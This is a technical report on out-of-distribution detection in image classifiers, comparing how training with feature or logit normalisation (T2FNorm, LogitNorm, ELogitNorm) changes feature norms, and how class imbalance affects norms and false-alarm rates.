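One training method divides each feature vector h by its own length and by τ, which is set to 0.1, so every vector has length 10 when it enters the final layer. Longer vectors normally lower the cross-entropy loss for correctly classified images, but here the original length has no effect on the loss. The network also uses normalised vectors to classify test images. To detect OOD images, it instead calculates the softmax probability or another score from h/τ, which keeps the differences in length.

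Suppose an ID image and an OOD image have feature vectors in the same direction, (0.8, 0.6), with norms of 0.9 and 0.15. Dividing by τ = 0.1 gives lengths of 9 and 1.5. With class weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1), the maximum softmax probability is 0.86 for the ID image and 0.57 for the OOD image. If the detector normalised both vectors to length 10, both images would score 0.88, so the score could not separate them.

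The norms in this example are close to the averages Regmi and colleagues measured with a ResNet-18, using pictures of house numbers as the OOD images. The CIFAR-100 figures come from the supplement to *T2FNorm*.

| Training data | Training method | Mean ID norm | Mean OOD norm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 6.16 | 5.43 | 1.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | T2FNorm | 0.90 | 0.15 | 6.01 |
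| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 11.83 | 10.32 | 1.15 |
| CIFAR-100 | T2FNorm | 0.90 | 0.32 | 2.88 |

T2FNorm shortened all the vectors, but shortened the OOD vectors far more. Across nine OOD collections, it reduced the FPR95 of the maximum softmax probability from 53.4% to 19.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 78.9% to 68.2% on CIFAR-100. GradNorm, which contains the L1 norm as a factor, improved even more, with its AUROC on CIFAR-10 rising from 59.3% to 96.6%.

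Most of this benefit disappears if the detector also normalises vectors when scoring. On CIFAR-10, FPR95 then rose from 19.7% to 48.7%, and on house numbers alone it rose from 9.0% to 50.4%. *Mahalanobis++* found that normalising vectors usually improved a distance score. The two results are compatible, since the Mahalanobis distance can detect an unusual direction without using length, whereas the softmax probability in a T2FNorm network depends heavily on length.

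Some scores may work best with partial normalisation. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proposes a score related to curvature in feature space. Full normalisation at scoring time made the curvature of ID and OOD images nearly identical, while partial normalisation widened the difference between their mean scores from 0.90 to 1.01.

### Using the unnormalised norm as the score

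In *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization*, Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023) normalised feature vectors to length 1 during training, then removed the normalisation and used the L2 norm itself as the detection score. The table gives AUROCs (%) for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| OOD images | ResNet-18, ordinary | ResNet-18, normalised | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, normalised |
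|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 77.8 | 97.4 | 85.8 | 98.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.0 | 88.7 | 77.7 | 90.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 80.5 | 91.1 | 77.8 | 91.9 |

The ordinary networks trained for 350 passes over the data and the normalised ones for 60 (ResNet-18) or 100 (ResNet-50), so longer training doesn't explain the gain. The gain was smaller on some near OOD images. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, normalisation raised the AUROC from 83.0% to 91.1% on house numbers, but from 73.2% to 77.1% on CIFAR-10.

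According to Haas and colleagues, length becomes more informative when the loss ignores it for the same geometric reason as in self-supervised learning. Every update that turns a vector also lengthens it, so a long vector reflects a large amount of turning during training. To test this, they sorted CIFAR-10 training images by their final norms and measured how much the features had changed from one pass to the next. The images with the longest vectors had changed most. They did not find this pattern in ordinary networks.

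Haas and colleagues also argue that ordinary training suppresses differences in norm. Late in training, classifiers often approach a state called neural collapse, in which the vectors of each class gather around a single point and all these points have the same norm. They suggest that the network equalizes these norms by producing similar norms for every input, including OOD images. Their plots support this by showing that an ordinary network produces similar average norms for CIFAR-10, house numbers, noise and scrambled images.

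But other results in the same study count against neural collapse as the main cause. When the ordinary ResNet-18 trained for 350 passes rather than 60, the AUROC of its norm rose from 65.6% to 77.8% on house numbers and from 77.1% to 81.0% on CIFAR-100. Collapse increases with longer training, so if it were the main cause, the norm should have become a worse detector.

The ID norms also moved in opposite directions in the two normalisation studies. In the normalised networks of Haas and colleagues, many ID images had norms above 10 and some had norms above 40, whereas T2FNorm reduced the average from 6.16 to 0.90. One possible reason is that the vectors entering the final layer had length 10 in T2FNorm and length 1 in the networks of Haas and colleagues. At length 10 the network can easily reach high confidence, and then the gradients are small and weight decay can shrink the features. At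 length 1 the loss is harder to reduce, so the features may keep changing direction and growing. This is a guess, because the studies also differed in batch size and other settings.

This difference weakens one explanation of T2FNorm. Regmi and colleagues suggest that training makes the network place ID features on a sphere, and that OOD features fall inside it because they lack the relevant patterns. But the loss is the same whether a feature vector has a length of 0.9 or 40 before normalization, so it does not favor lengths near 1, even though the average ID norm of 0.90 is close to the radius of a unit sphere.

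### Why a plain penalty doesn't widen the gap

If smaller norms made detection easier, penalizing the norm in the training loss should help. The supplement to *T2FNorm* describes an experiment with such a penalty, set to 0.01 times the L2 norm of the features. In *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) tried a similar penalty on the norm of the logits, using a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10.

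| Training loss | Mean ID norm | Mean OOD norm | Ratio | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (feature norms) | 11.8 | 10.3 | 1.15 | 53.4 | 90.7 |
| With feature norm penalty | 3.0 | 2.8 | 1.07 | 50.9 | 89.1 |
| Cross-entropy (logit norms) | 12.80 | 10.91 | 1.17 | 49.5 | 91.6 |
| With logit norm penalty | 1.90 | 1.74 | 1.09 | 57.6 | 73.3 |

The feature penalty cut the norms by almost three-quarters but reduced FPR95 by only 2.5 points and slightly lowered AUROC. The logit penalty made both measures worse. T2FNorm reduced FPR95 to 19.7% because it lowered the OOD norms much more than the ID norms.

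The relative gap between ID and OOD norms matters more than their absolute size because multiplying every feature vector by the same number doesn't change how a norm-based detector ranks the images. If all the vectors in the table had shrunk in proportion, an ID norm of 3.0 would have come with an OOD norm of about 2.6. With the penalty, the OOD norm was 2.8, so the relative gap narrowed.

The first row may mix results from two networks. Its norms match those of the CIFAR-100 network in another part of the supplement, but its detection results match those of the CIFAR-10 network. The conclusion doesn't depend on this, because the CIFAR-10 network's average norms were 6.16 and 5.43, a ratio that is also only 1.13.

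The penalty's gradient acts only on the length of each feature vector, pulling it straight towards the origin. The network can therefore reduce the penalty by scaling down its features for all inputs, familiar or not, and enlarging the final layer's weights to compensate. Scaling down the features does not reduce a normalised loss, because that loss depends only on the vectors' direction.

The ratio of the mean norms is an incomplete guide to detection because it does not reflect how much the norms vary within each group or how the score uses them. When Regmi and colleagues normalised by the L1 norm instead of the L2 norm, the ratio for features rose from 5.8 to 8.5, but FPR95 worsened from 19.7% to 24.0%. The ratio for logits, which determine the softmax probability, fell from 6.0 to 3.5.

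### LogitNorm

Wei and colleagues proposed a different remedy, LogitNorm, which normalises the logits during training. With z as the vector of all the logits, the loss is

L = −log [ exp(z_y / (τ‖z‖)) / Σ_c exp(z_c / (τ‖z‖)) ]

Dividing the logit vector by τ times its norm gives it a fixed length of 1/τ. τ must be small, or the network cannot reach high confidence even on easy images. With ten classes and τ = 1, the loss can never fall below 0.80. Wei and colleagues used τ = 0.04 for CIFAR-10, so the length is 25 and the loss can come very close to zero.

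In the Wide ResNet, LogitNorm produced mean logit norms of 1.48 for ID images and 0.49 for OOD images, a ratio of 3.0. The logit penalty produced a somewhat higher ID norm of 1.90, but a ratio of only 1.09. Across six OOD collections, LogitNorm reduced the FPR95 of the maximum softmax probability from 49.5% to 15.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 79.8% to 58.5% on CIFAR-100.

LogitNorm also changes the feature norms, though less than T2FNorm does. In ResNet-18 experiments by Regmi and colleagues, the ratio of ID to OOD feature norms was 2.83 with LogitNorm and 6.01 with T2FNorm on CIFAR-10, and 1.37 and 2.88 on CIFAR-100.

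LogitNorm's benefit depends on the detection score. Regmi and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 it raised the energy score's FPR95, averaged over three architectures, from 34.5% to 55.3%, while T2FNorm reduced it to 20.1%. Wei and colleagues had reported that LogitNorm lowered the energy score's FPR95 from 26.8% to 19.1%, but they divided the logits by 0.1 before calculating the score. LogitNorm leaves the original logits very small, so the energy score probably needs some rescaling of this kind.

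### Distance to the decision boundaries

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, describe two kinds of feature collapse. In dimensional collapse, the features vary along only a few directions. They found this in a ResNet-18 trained with LogitNorm on CIFAR-10, where many directions had almost no variation. Dimensional collapse could reduce accuracy and harm scores that rely on varied features. In origin collapse, OOD features gather near the origin, which is what this report calls the norm gap. Ding and colleagues treat it as a defect because they would prefer uncertain images to lie near the boundaries between classes.

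They argue that LogitNorm encourages collapse towards the origin because the norm of the logits is roughly proportional to the norm of the features. Their measurements support the proportionality, but the proof has a gap. A 512-dimensional feature vector of any length can be perpendicular to the weight vectors of all ten classes, which makes its logits zero apart from the biases. Scaling all the logits also leaves LogitNorm's loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't favor shorter vectors. The evidence for dimensional collapse is therefore stronger than the explanation of origin collapse.

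Their replacement, ELogitNorm, divides the logits by the average distance from the feature vector to the boundaries between the predicted class c and every other class:

D(h) = (1/(C − 1)) Σ_{i≠c} |(w_c − w_i)·h + b_c − b_i| / ‖w_c − w_i‖

Here C is the number of classes. Suppose there are three classes with weight vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and no biases. The feature vectors (5, 0) and (4, 3) both have a norm of 5 and belong to class 1. But (4, 3) is much closer to the boundary with class 2, so its average distance is 2.35, compared with 4.27 for (5, 0). LogitNorm's divisors, before multiplying by τ, are much closer together, at 6.40 for (4, 3) and 7.07 for (5, 0).

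Without biases, doubling h doubles D(h), so ELogitNorm also removes the reward for lengthening h. It has no τ to tune. The next table gives AUROCs, in per cent, for the maximum softmax probability. The ImageNet-1K network is a ResNet-50 and the others are ResNet-18s; ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K.

| Training data | OOD images | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm | ELogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
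| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.0 | 92.3 | 92.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.7 | 96.7 | 96.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.3 | 78.5 | 79.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.8 | 81.5 | 84.5 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 83.3 | 82.7 | 83.1 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 90.1 | 93.0 | 93.6 |
| ImageNet-1K | Near | 76.0 | 74.6 | 76.9 |
| ImageNet-1K | Far | 85.2 | 91.5 | 93.2 |

ELogitNorm matched or beat LogitNorm in all eight comparisons, although the differences on CIFAR-10 were tiny. Neither method improved detection of near OOD images much on the datasets with more classes, where ordinary cross-entropy was best in two of three cases. ELogitNorm could also worsen detection with other scores. On ImageNet-200, it reduced the near OOD AUROC of SCALE, which stretches feature vectors before scoring, from 84.8% to 80.8%. Ding and colleagues measured detection but not average norms under ELogitNorm, so its effect on the norm gap is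 less certain.

### Comparing the requirements and costs

The accuracies below are percentages before and after the change in training. All come from ResNet-18s except the CIFAR-100 result with L2 normalisation, which comes from a ResNet-50. The LogitNorm and ELogitNorm results are from Ding and colleagues, who trained for 200 passes over the data.

| Method | What training constrains | Auxiliary outliers? | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
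|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectosphere | Norms of ID images and outliers | Yes | No separate figure | No separate figure |
| Feature norm penalty | Size of the feature norm | No | No separate figure | No separate figure |
| T2FNorm | Feature length entering the final layer, fixed at 10 | No | 94.8 → 94.9 | 77.0 → 76.4 |
| L2 normalisation | Feature length entering the final layer, fixed at 1 | No | 93.7 → 92.6 | 74.2 → 74.7 |
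| LogitNorm | Length of the logit vector | No | 95.1 → 94.8 | 77.5 → 76.1 |
| ELogitNorm | Logits relative to boundary distance | No | 95.1 → 95.1 | 77.5 → 77.4 |

Most of the losses in accuracy are small, and they depend on how long the network trains. The normalised ResNet-18 of Haas and colleagues was 1.1 points less accurate than a network that trained almost six times as long, but 2.8 points more accurate when both trained for 60 passes. ELogitNorm lost about 0.6 points on each CIFAR set after only 100 passes. Wei and colleagues found that LogitNorm lowered the accuracy of a Wide ResNet by only about 0.1 points on each set.

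Normalisation is the safer choice when a designer doesn't know what unfamiliar images to expect, because it doesn't depend on a sample of outliers. T2FNorm and the method of Haas and colleagues have the most direct evidence of a wider norm gap, but it comes from the CIFAR sets. ELogitNorm has better evidence at ImageNet scale. All these tests used convolutional networks, and Ding and colleagues note that no training method in the OpenOOD benchmark has used a vision transformer. It is not yet known whether normalising in training would correct the reversed norm gap in some vision transformers.

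## Do rare classes have longer or shorter feature vectors?

Most of the networks described so far were trained on about the same number of images per class. When class sizes differ, rare classes have longer feature vectors than common ones in mathematical models and in measurements on training images, but some papers on long-tailed recognition assume they are shorter. Both could be true of the same network, since it may produce long vectors for the few images of rare classes it was trained on and short vectors for new images of those classes. The vectors for new images matter more for detection, because those are the images a detector scores in use.

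### A toy problem

The argument that rare classes have longer feature vectors starts from weight decay and similar penalties, which discourage large values. Each class has one weight vector in the final layer, however many images it has, but each training image has its own feature vector. Lengthening a class's feature vectors therefore adds more to the total penalty when the class has many images than when it has few.

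Suppose a class has n training images, all with features of length h, and a weight vector of length w that points in the same direction. Every image must reach the same logit m. Training then minimises

w² + n·h², subject to w·h = m

Substituting w = m/h turns the penalty into m²/h² + n·h². Its derivative is zero when h⁴ = m²/n, which gives

h = √m · n^(−1/4) and w = √m · n^(1/4)

With m = 10, a class of 100 images has features of length 1 and a weight vector of length 10. For a class with a single image, both lengths are 3.16. An imbalance ratio of 100 therefore makes the tail features about 3.2 times as long as the head features and the tail weight vector shorter by the same factor.

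This simplification treats each class separately, sets the same target logit for all of them, and penalises features directly, whereas ordinary weight decay penalises only the network's weights.

### Models with free features

Several groups have proved more careful versions of this result. They use the unconstrained features model, which replaces everything before the final layer with a freely chosen feature vector for each training image. The justification is that a large enough network can map its training images to almost any set of vectors. Since the model cannot process new images, its results apply only to training examples.

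Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues (2022), in *Imbalance Trouble*, studied the case where half of the classes are large, half are small, and all classes in each half have the same size. They minimised the total squared length of the weights and features while requiring the correct logit to beat every other logit by at least 1. Cross-entropy training approaches the same arrangement, up to scale, as the penalties on weights and features shrink to zero. With k classes and an imbalance ratio of R, the feature norms satisfy

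‖h_head‖² / ‖h_tail‖² = [(1 − 2/k)/√R + q] / [(1 − 2/k) + q], where q = 1/(k·√((R + 1)/2))

A similar formula covers the weight vectors. For an imbalance ratio of 100, the two formulas give these ratios:

| Number of classes | Tail feature norm ÷ head feature norm | Head weight norm ÷ tail weight norm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.51 | 1.73 |
| 10 | 2.94 | 2.40 |
| 100 | 3.14 | 3.06 |

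Both ratios approach the toy problem's 3.16 as the number of classes grows. With two classes there is no difference, because the two weight vectors are exact opposites and images of both classes depend on them equally.

Thrampoulidis and colleagues tested the model with ResNet-18s trained far past zero training error on unbalanced versions of CIFAR-10 and two simpler image sets. The networks came closer to the predicted arrangement than to the symmetrical one that balanced classes produce, but the match got worse as the imbalance increased. The match was also consistently better for the weight vectors than for the features, so the prediction about feature norms is less well supported than the one about weights.

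### Very small classes

The rule that smaller classes have longer features can break down when a class is so small that fitting it is hardly worth the penalty. Dang, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks*, solved the free-feature model for any set of class sizes, using squared error instead of cross-entropy and no biases. Let N be the total number of training images, n_k the number in class k, and λ_W and λ_H the strengths of the penalties on weights and features. Their theorem can be rearranged to give

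‖h_k‖² = √(λ_W/λ_H) · (1/√n_k) · (1 − √(a/n_k)), with a = N²·λ_W·λ_H

for any class with more than a images. At or below that size, the features have length zero. The factor 1/√n_k is the toy result again. The last factor is the output that the network reaches for the correct class, where the target is 1. Squared error allows the network to fall short of its target, and it falls furthest short for small classes.

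If the threshold a is 10 images, the formula gives these values:

| Images in the class | Output for the correct class | Feature norm, relative to the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 160 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 4,000 | 0.95 | 0.44 |

Features get longer as class size increases up to 4a images, then get shorter. A class of 11 images has shorter features than a class of 1,000. Under Lemma 4.3 in the same paper, however, the larger of two classes never has the longer features. One fraction in the lemma's printed ratio is upside down compared with the theorem. The lemma's conclusion is guaranteed only if both classes have at least 4a images.

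*Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model* (Dang, Tran and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by the same group, uses assumptions closer to an ordinary classifier. It uses cross-entropy and requires every feature coordinate to be zero or positive, as it is after a ReLU. The squared feature norm is then proportional to M_k/√n_k, where M_k is the margin by which the correct logit exceeds the others. The margin grows with class size n_k, which works against the factor 1/√n_k, so, as Dang and colleagues point out, larger classes do not always have shorter features. Their model guarantees an order only for the weight vectors, where a larger class's vector is never shorter than a smaller class's.

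With ten classes, their formula predicts that features are longest when a class is about three times the size below which its features vanish. If a tail class has that size and a head class is 100 times larger, the tail features are about twice as long as the head features. The toy problem gives a factor of 3.2 because it assumes the same margin for both classes.

A small class's features vanish as part of what researchers call minority collapse. In the cross-entropy model, the features vanish for every class with at most N²·λ_W·λ_H·K/(K − 1) images, where K is the number of classes. These classes also get identical weight vectors, so the network cannot tell them apart. A norm-based detector would give their training images the lowest possible score.

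Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, derived an exact threshold for a model with biases and two class sizes. They also argue that the effect of a fixed imbalance ratio fades as the training set grows. In Dang and colleagues' formula, this can happen only if the penalties shrink as data are added, because the threshold rises with N² while each class grows only with N.

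Collapse requires strong penalties or severe imbalance. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that, at any finite imbalance ratio, it does not occur when the penalties are small enough. A network that classifies all its training images correctly has not collapsed in this way, so its rare classes are more likely to have longer feature vectors than shorter ones on the training set.

The experiments supporting these formulas were set up to resemble the models. In 2023, Dang and colleagues removed batch normalisation from a six-layer network and trained it for 12,000 passes over a CIFAR-10 subset whose classes had between 100 and 500 images. In 2024, Dang and colleagues added a direct penalty on the feature vectors. Ordinary classifiers have no such penalty and train for far fewer passes, so their norms have to be measured.

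### Measurements on trained networks

In *Exploring Weight Balancing on Long-Tailed Recognition Problem*, Hasegawa and Sato (2023) measured feature norms in ResNet-34s trained on long-tailed datasets, including CIFAR10-LT and CIFAR100-LT. In *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?*, Peng, Chen and Gu (2026) measured them in several networks trained on the same two datasets, as part of their argument for a detector that normalises features.

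| Study | Weight decay | Images | Tail feature norm compared with head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasegawa and Sato | Yes | Training | 2 to 5 times as long |
| Hasegawa and Sato | No | Training | Almost no relation to class size |
| Hasegawa and Sato | Yes | Test | No such effect |
| Peng and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | About 1.13 to 1.49 times as long |

With weight decay, Hasegawa and Sato's training results agree with the theory in direction and roughly in size. The pattern appeared with both ordinary cross-entropy and a class-balanced loss, which weights each image in inverse proportion to the size of its class. The toy problem suggests why reweighting makes little difference. Every image must reach the same logit, so the weight on its loss doesn't enter the calculation. Logit adjustment, by contrast, requires a tail image to beat the head classes by a larger margin, which in the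 toy problem means a larger m and still longer tail features.

Weight decay creates the trade-off the theory depends on. Without any penalty, the weights and features can both grow arbitrarily long, and nothing pushes the network to keep the features of large classes short. In theory, extremely long training can produce the same arrangement without a penalty, but Hasegawa and Sato did not see this in practice.

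Ordinary weight decay can shrink features indirectly, through the network's earlier layers. In Hasegawa and Sato's experiments, it reduced the average scale factor in batch normalisation from 1.00 to 0.04 on CIFAR10-LT and to 0.06 on CIFAR100-LT. This reduced feature norms, most of all for the head classes, so the tail features were long only in comparison with the head features.

Hasegawa and Sato averaged the feature vectors of each class and then took the norm of the average, whereas a detector uses the norm of each image's own vector. The two can behave differently because the norm of the average falls when the vectors of a class point in different directions. For example, the vectors (3, 0) and (0, 3) both have a norm of 3, but their average, (1.5, 1.5), has a norm of about 2.1.

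Averaging a class's feature vectors before measuring the norm should matter little for training images in a network with weight decay, since Hasegawa and Sato found that the features of each class pointed in very similar directions. It could matter more for test images, whose features tend to be more scattered. If the features of tail-class test images are the most scattered, their average could be short even though the individual vectors are long. The lack of an effect of class size on test images is therefore good evidence that the training pattern does not simply carry over, but weaker evidence about the norms of individual test images.

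The ratios reported by Peng and colleagues are harder to interpret because they do not specify which images they measured. They probably used training images, since they use the norms to explain why a distance score fitted to training features goes wrong. Their networks were trained with various methods, and differences in training method, weight decay or how they averaged the norms could explain why their ratios are smaller than those of Hasegawa and Sato.

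### Feature norms and weight norms

Some confusion about rare classes comes from mixing up the norm of the feature vector with the norm of a class's weight vector. The feature norm scales every class's logit by the same factor, but the weight norm differs from class to class and can bias the classifier toward some classes.

Suppose a head class has a weight vector of length 2 and a tail class has one of length 1, with no biases. A tail-class image has a feature vector of length 5, whose cosine similarity is 0.6 with the head weights and 0.8 with the tail weights. The feature vector points more towards the tail class, but the head logit is 2 × 5 × 0.6 = 6 and the tail logit is 1 × 5 × 0.8 = 4, so the classifier wrongly predicts the head class. Doubling the feature norm doubles both logits, to 12 and 8, and the prediction stays wrong. Correcting it requires changing the weights or the direction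 of the feature vector.

Ordinary training tends to give head classes longer weight vectors. Li, Cheung and Jiang (2023), in *Feature-Balanced Loss for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*, explain this through the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. Each training image raises the logit of its own class and lowers those of all the others. A tail class has few images to raise its logit and many to lower it, so its weight vector stays short. In the free-feature models, the weight norm rises with class size while the feature norm usually falls, so inferring one trend from the other can get the direction wrong.

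The two norms can also change independently. Hasegawa and Sato studied weight balancing, a method that trains a network normally, then freezes its features and retrains the final layer with weight decay and a class-balanced loss. They proved that, under certain conditions, each class's new weight vector becomes nearly proportional to the average of its training features. The tail classes have longer average features, so their weight vectors become longer, reversing the usual order.

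With this second stage, average accuracy on the smallest classes of CIFAR100-LT rose from 13.9% to 25.6%. The proof requires many classes or a high imbalance ratio, and on CIFAR10-LT the retraining did not lengthen the tail weights. Because the features are frozen, every image keeps its feature norm, so a detector that uses only the feature norm would give the same scores before and after the second stage.

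### Evidence for shorter tail vectors

The feature-balanced loss proposed by Li and colleagues is designed to lengthen tail features. During training it replaces the logit z_j of class j with

z_j − α · log(n_max/n_j) / ‖h‖

where n_max is the size of the largest class and α grows from nearly zero as training proceeds. The subtracted term is zero for the largest class. For a class 100 times smaller, log 100 is 4.61, so with α = 1 the class loses 2.30 from its logit when the feature norm is 2, but only 0.46 when the norm is 10. The network can therefore reduce the handicap on a tail-class image by giving it a longer feature vector. For an image of the largest class the term has the opposite effect, since a short vector puts the rival classes at a greater disadvantage.

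Li and colleagues plotted the feature norms of test images by class for CIFAR10-LT and CIFAR100-LT. They report that their loss gave tail classes longer features than cross-entropy did, and that the difference was larger for smaller classes. This is evidence that training can change the norms of new tail-class images. But the comparison is between two losses for the same class, so it doesn't establish that tail features were shorter than head features under cross-entropy.

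They argue for longer tail features because tail classes have short weight vectors, which lower the tail logits, and longer features would compensate. In the free-feature models, ordinary training with weight decay already produces this compensation on the training images, so tail features could be too short only on new images.

On CIFAR10-LT, the new loss raised a ResNet-32's accuracy from 71.1% to 82.5% overall and from 44.6% to 81.9% on the smallest class, while accuracy on the largest class fell from 91.0% to 88.1%. Longer features may not be the main reason for the improvement, since Li and colleagues list 80.9% for logit adjustment, which has no term for the feature norm. Their loss is itself a form of logit adjustment whose strength, α/‖h‖, varies from image to image.

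In their study of medical images, Anudeep and Sundaresan write that the correlation between feature norms and class frequency leads classifiers that depend on vector length to favour head classes. However, the feature norm alone cannot have this effect, although unequal weight norms can.

Their comparison of final layers gives the claim only limited support. Replacing an ordinary linear layer with a cosine layer raised accuracy from 48.2% to 50.3% on retinal images and from 73.7% to 74.5% on tissue samples, but lowered it from 62.6% to 62.4% on skin images. A cosine layer removes both the feature norm and the weight norm, so even the gains don't show which norm was reducing accuracy. A more flexible classifier, also using normalised features, reached 66.0%, 77.5% and 72.3% on the same three datasets. Most of its improvement over the linear layer therefore came from something other than removing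 the norm.

Draganov and colleagues' simulations of self-supervised learning provide the clearest measurement of shorter vectors for rare classes. Their setting differs from an ordinary classifier in both the loss and the layer measured. The loss does not depend on the length of the embeddings, and there are no class weight vectors, so there is no trade-off between weights and features in producing a large logit.

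The same reasoning may apply to classifiers trained with feature normalisation, such as T2FNorm, because their loss also doesn't depend on the original length of the features. If such a classifier is trained on long-tailed data, the tail features may not be longer, even on the training images.

### Why new tail images can have short vectors

A tail class tends to have a short weight vector, so its training images need long feature vectors to reach a high logit. Because there are only a few of these images, the network can produce much of that length by memorising their details, such as an unusual background. A new image of the class lacks these details, so its feature vector can be shorter. The new image activates only the general features of the class, which the network has had few examples to learn from.

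A tail class can have longer feature vectors than a head class on training images but shorter ones on test images. Suppose a feature vector has two coordinates, one that responds to the general appearance of a class and one that responds to memorised details. A tail-class training image might give (2, 5), with a norm of 5.4, while a new image of the same class might give (2, 0), with a norm of 2. A head class has enough images for the network to learn its general appearance well, so its training and test images might both give (4, 0), with a norm of 4.

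Park and colleagues found a similar split between training images and new ones in a network trained on random labels. A tail class is a milder case because its images have something in common, but the network may have too few examples to learn what it is.

Features can also differ greatly between training and test images. Hasegawa and Sato measured how well features separate the classes, using the ratio of the variation between classes to the variation within them. On CIFAR100-LT with weight decay, the ratio was about 28,700 for training images and 107 for test images. Without weight decay, it was 128 and 42. Weight decay improved the separation on both sets, but it also widened the gap between them from a factor of 3 to about 270. Weight decay, which produced much longer tail features in training, therefore also made training features a poorer guide to test features.

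Hong and Ling cite an experimental study that found the same limit in balanced data. Each class's features gathered around a single point in the training set, as the free-feature models predict, but not on the test images of CIFAR-10 or two simpler datasets.

Accuracy also falls steeply for new tail-class images. In Li and colleagues' CIFAR100-LT experiments, a network trained with cross-entropy correctly classified 89% of the test images in the largest class and 2% in the smallest, which had five training images. This low accuracy suggests, but doesn't prove, that new tail-class images have shorter feature vectors, because images that are hard to classify tend to have shorter vectors even when class sizes are equal.

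The evidence that tail classes have longer feature vectors on training images is thus much stronger than the evidence that they have shorter ones on test images. Hasegawa and Sato found only that tail classes did not have longer vectors on test images, and their measure may not capture differences between individual vectors. To predict how a norm-based detector will treat rare classes, a designer needs the norms of individual tail-class images that the network did not train on. The few available tail images are usually all in the training set, where their norms can be misleadingly large, so it is worth holding some back to measure.

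## How frequency effects produce false alarms, and how to correct them

A norm-based detector usually applies the same threshold to every image, so if feature norms depend on class frequency, some classes will produce more false alarms than others. Several corrections reduce these false alarms, but each has a drawback.

### One threshold for unequal classes

Suppose the feature norms of new images are normally distributed within each group, with a standard deviation of 1.5 and a mean of 10 for head classes, 8 for tail classes and 6 for OOD images. If 90% of the validation images come from head classes and the rest from tail classes, a threshold that accepts 95% of the whole validation set is about 7.1.

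| Group | Average norm | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Head classes | 10 | 3% |
| Tail classes | 8 | 27% |
| OOD images | 6 | 76% |

The overall false alarm rate on the validation set is the target 5%, but a tail image is about ten times as likely to be rejected as a head image. On a test set with equal numbers of head and tail images, the detector would reject about 15% of ID images, three times the target.

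Balancing the validation set would lower the threshold to about 6.0 and the tail false alarm rate to about 10%, but the detector would then catch only 51% of the OOD images.

The problem disappears if new tail images have longer vectors than head images. If tail norms average 12, the threshold is about 7.6, and the detector rejects 5.5% of head images, 0.2% of tail images and 86% of OOD images. But tail norms can be longer on training images than on new ones. If the designer sets the threshold of 7.6 on training images and new tail images average 8, the detector rejects 40% of the new tail images.

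### Measured false alarms

Shin and Chung measured false alarms by class for ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR10-LT, with pictures of house numbers as the OOD images. They scored images by maximum softmax probability, set the threshold to catch 95% of the OOD images, and counted the ID images wrongly flagged. The rare classes were the smallest third. PASCL, the method of Wang and colleagues, adds a contrastive loss that pushes tail images away from auxiliary outliers. All figures are percentages.

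| Training | False alarms, all classes | False alarms, rare classes | Mean confidence, rare classes | Mean confidence, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 61.49 | 80.17 | 90.16 | 87.03 |
| Logit adjustment (LA) | 52.64 | 66.04 | 89.54 | 81.65 |
| Outlier exposure (OE) | 15.74 | 25.64 | 46.64 | 10.91 |
| LA and OE | 17.92 | 28.45 | 46.63 | 10.94 |
| PASCL | 13.40 | 18.41 | 48.84 | 11.00 |

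After ordinary cross-entropy training, the network was almost as confident about images of house numbers as about rare-class images, and the detector wrongly flagged four in five of the rare-class images. OE reduced false alarms for every group, but proportionally less for rare classes, whose rate went from 1.3 times the average with cross-entropy to 1.6 times with OE.

These results come from a softmax score, so they don't show how a norm threshold would perform on the same classes. Shin and Chung report this breakdown for the norm only in a network trained with Representation Norm Amplification, their method for widening the norm gap. In that network, the rates were 10.94% on average and 15.32% for rare classes.

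GradNorm is a closer comparison for ordinary training because it multiplies the L1 feature norm by a measure of confidence. In *Detecting Out-of-distribution Data through In-distribution Class Prior*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested it on a ResNet-101 trained on a heavily imbalanced subset of ImageNet. They compared OOD images separately with head classes (more than 100 training images) and tail classes (fewer than 20).

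At a threshold that accepted 95% of the ID images in each group, GradNorm also accepted more OOD images for tail classes than for head classes on all four OOD collections. On iNaturalist's photographs of plants and animals, the rates were 75.8% for the tail and 66.5% for the head. Yet GradNorm's AUROC was higher for tail classes than for head classes on three collections and almost the same on iNaturalist. The tail's higher error rate therefore seems to come from its lowest-scoring images, while a typical tail image was no harder to separate from OOD images than a typical head image.

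Jiang and colleagues also tested whether imbalance harms detection beyond the effect of having less data. They trained networks on balanced and imbalanced ImageNet subsets of the same size. With all four scores they compared, including energy and GradNorm, detection was generally worse after imbalanced training, so a smaller training set can't fully explain the weaker detection on long-tailed data.

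### A threshold for each predicted class

The most direct correction is to give each class its own threshold. In the example with averages of 10 and 8, thresholds of about 7.5 for head classes and 5.5 for tail classes would reject 5% of the images in each group. Dividing each norm by the average for the predicted class has a similar effect.

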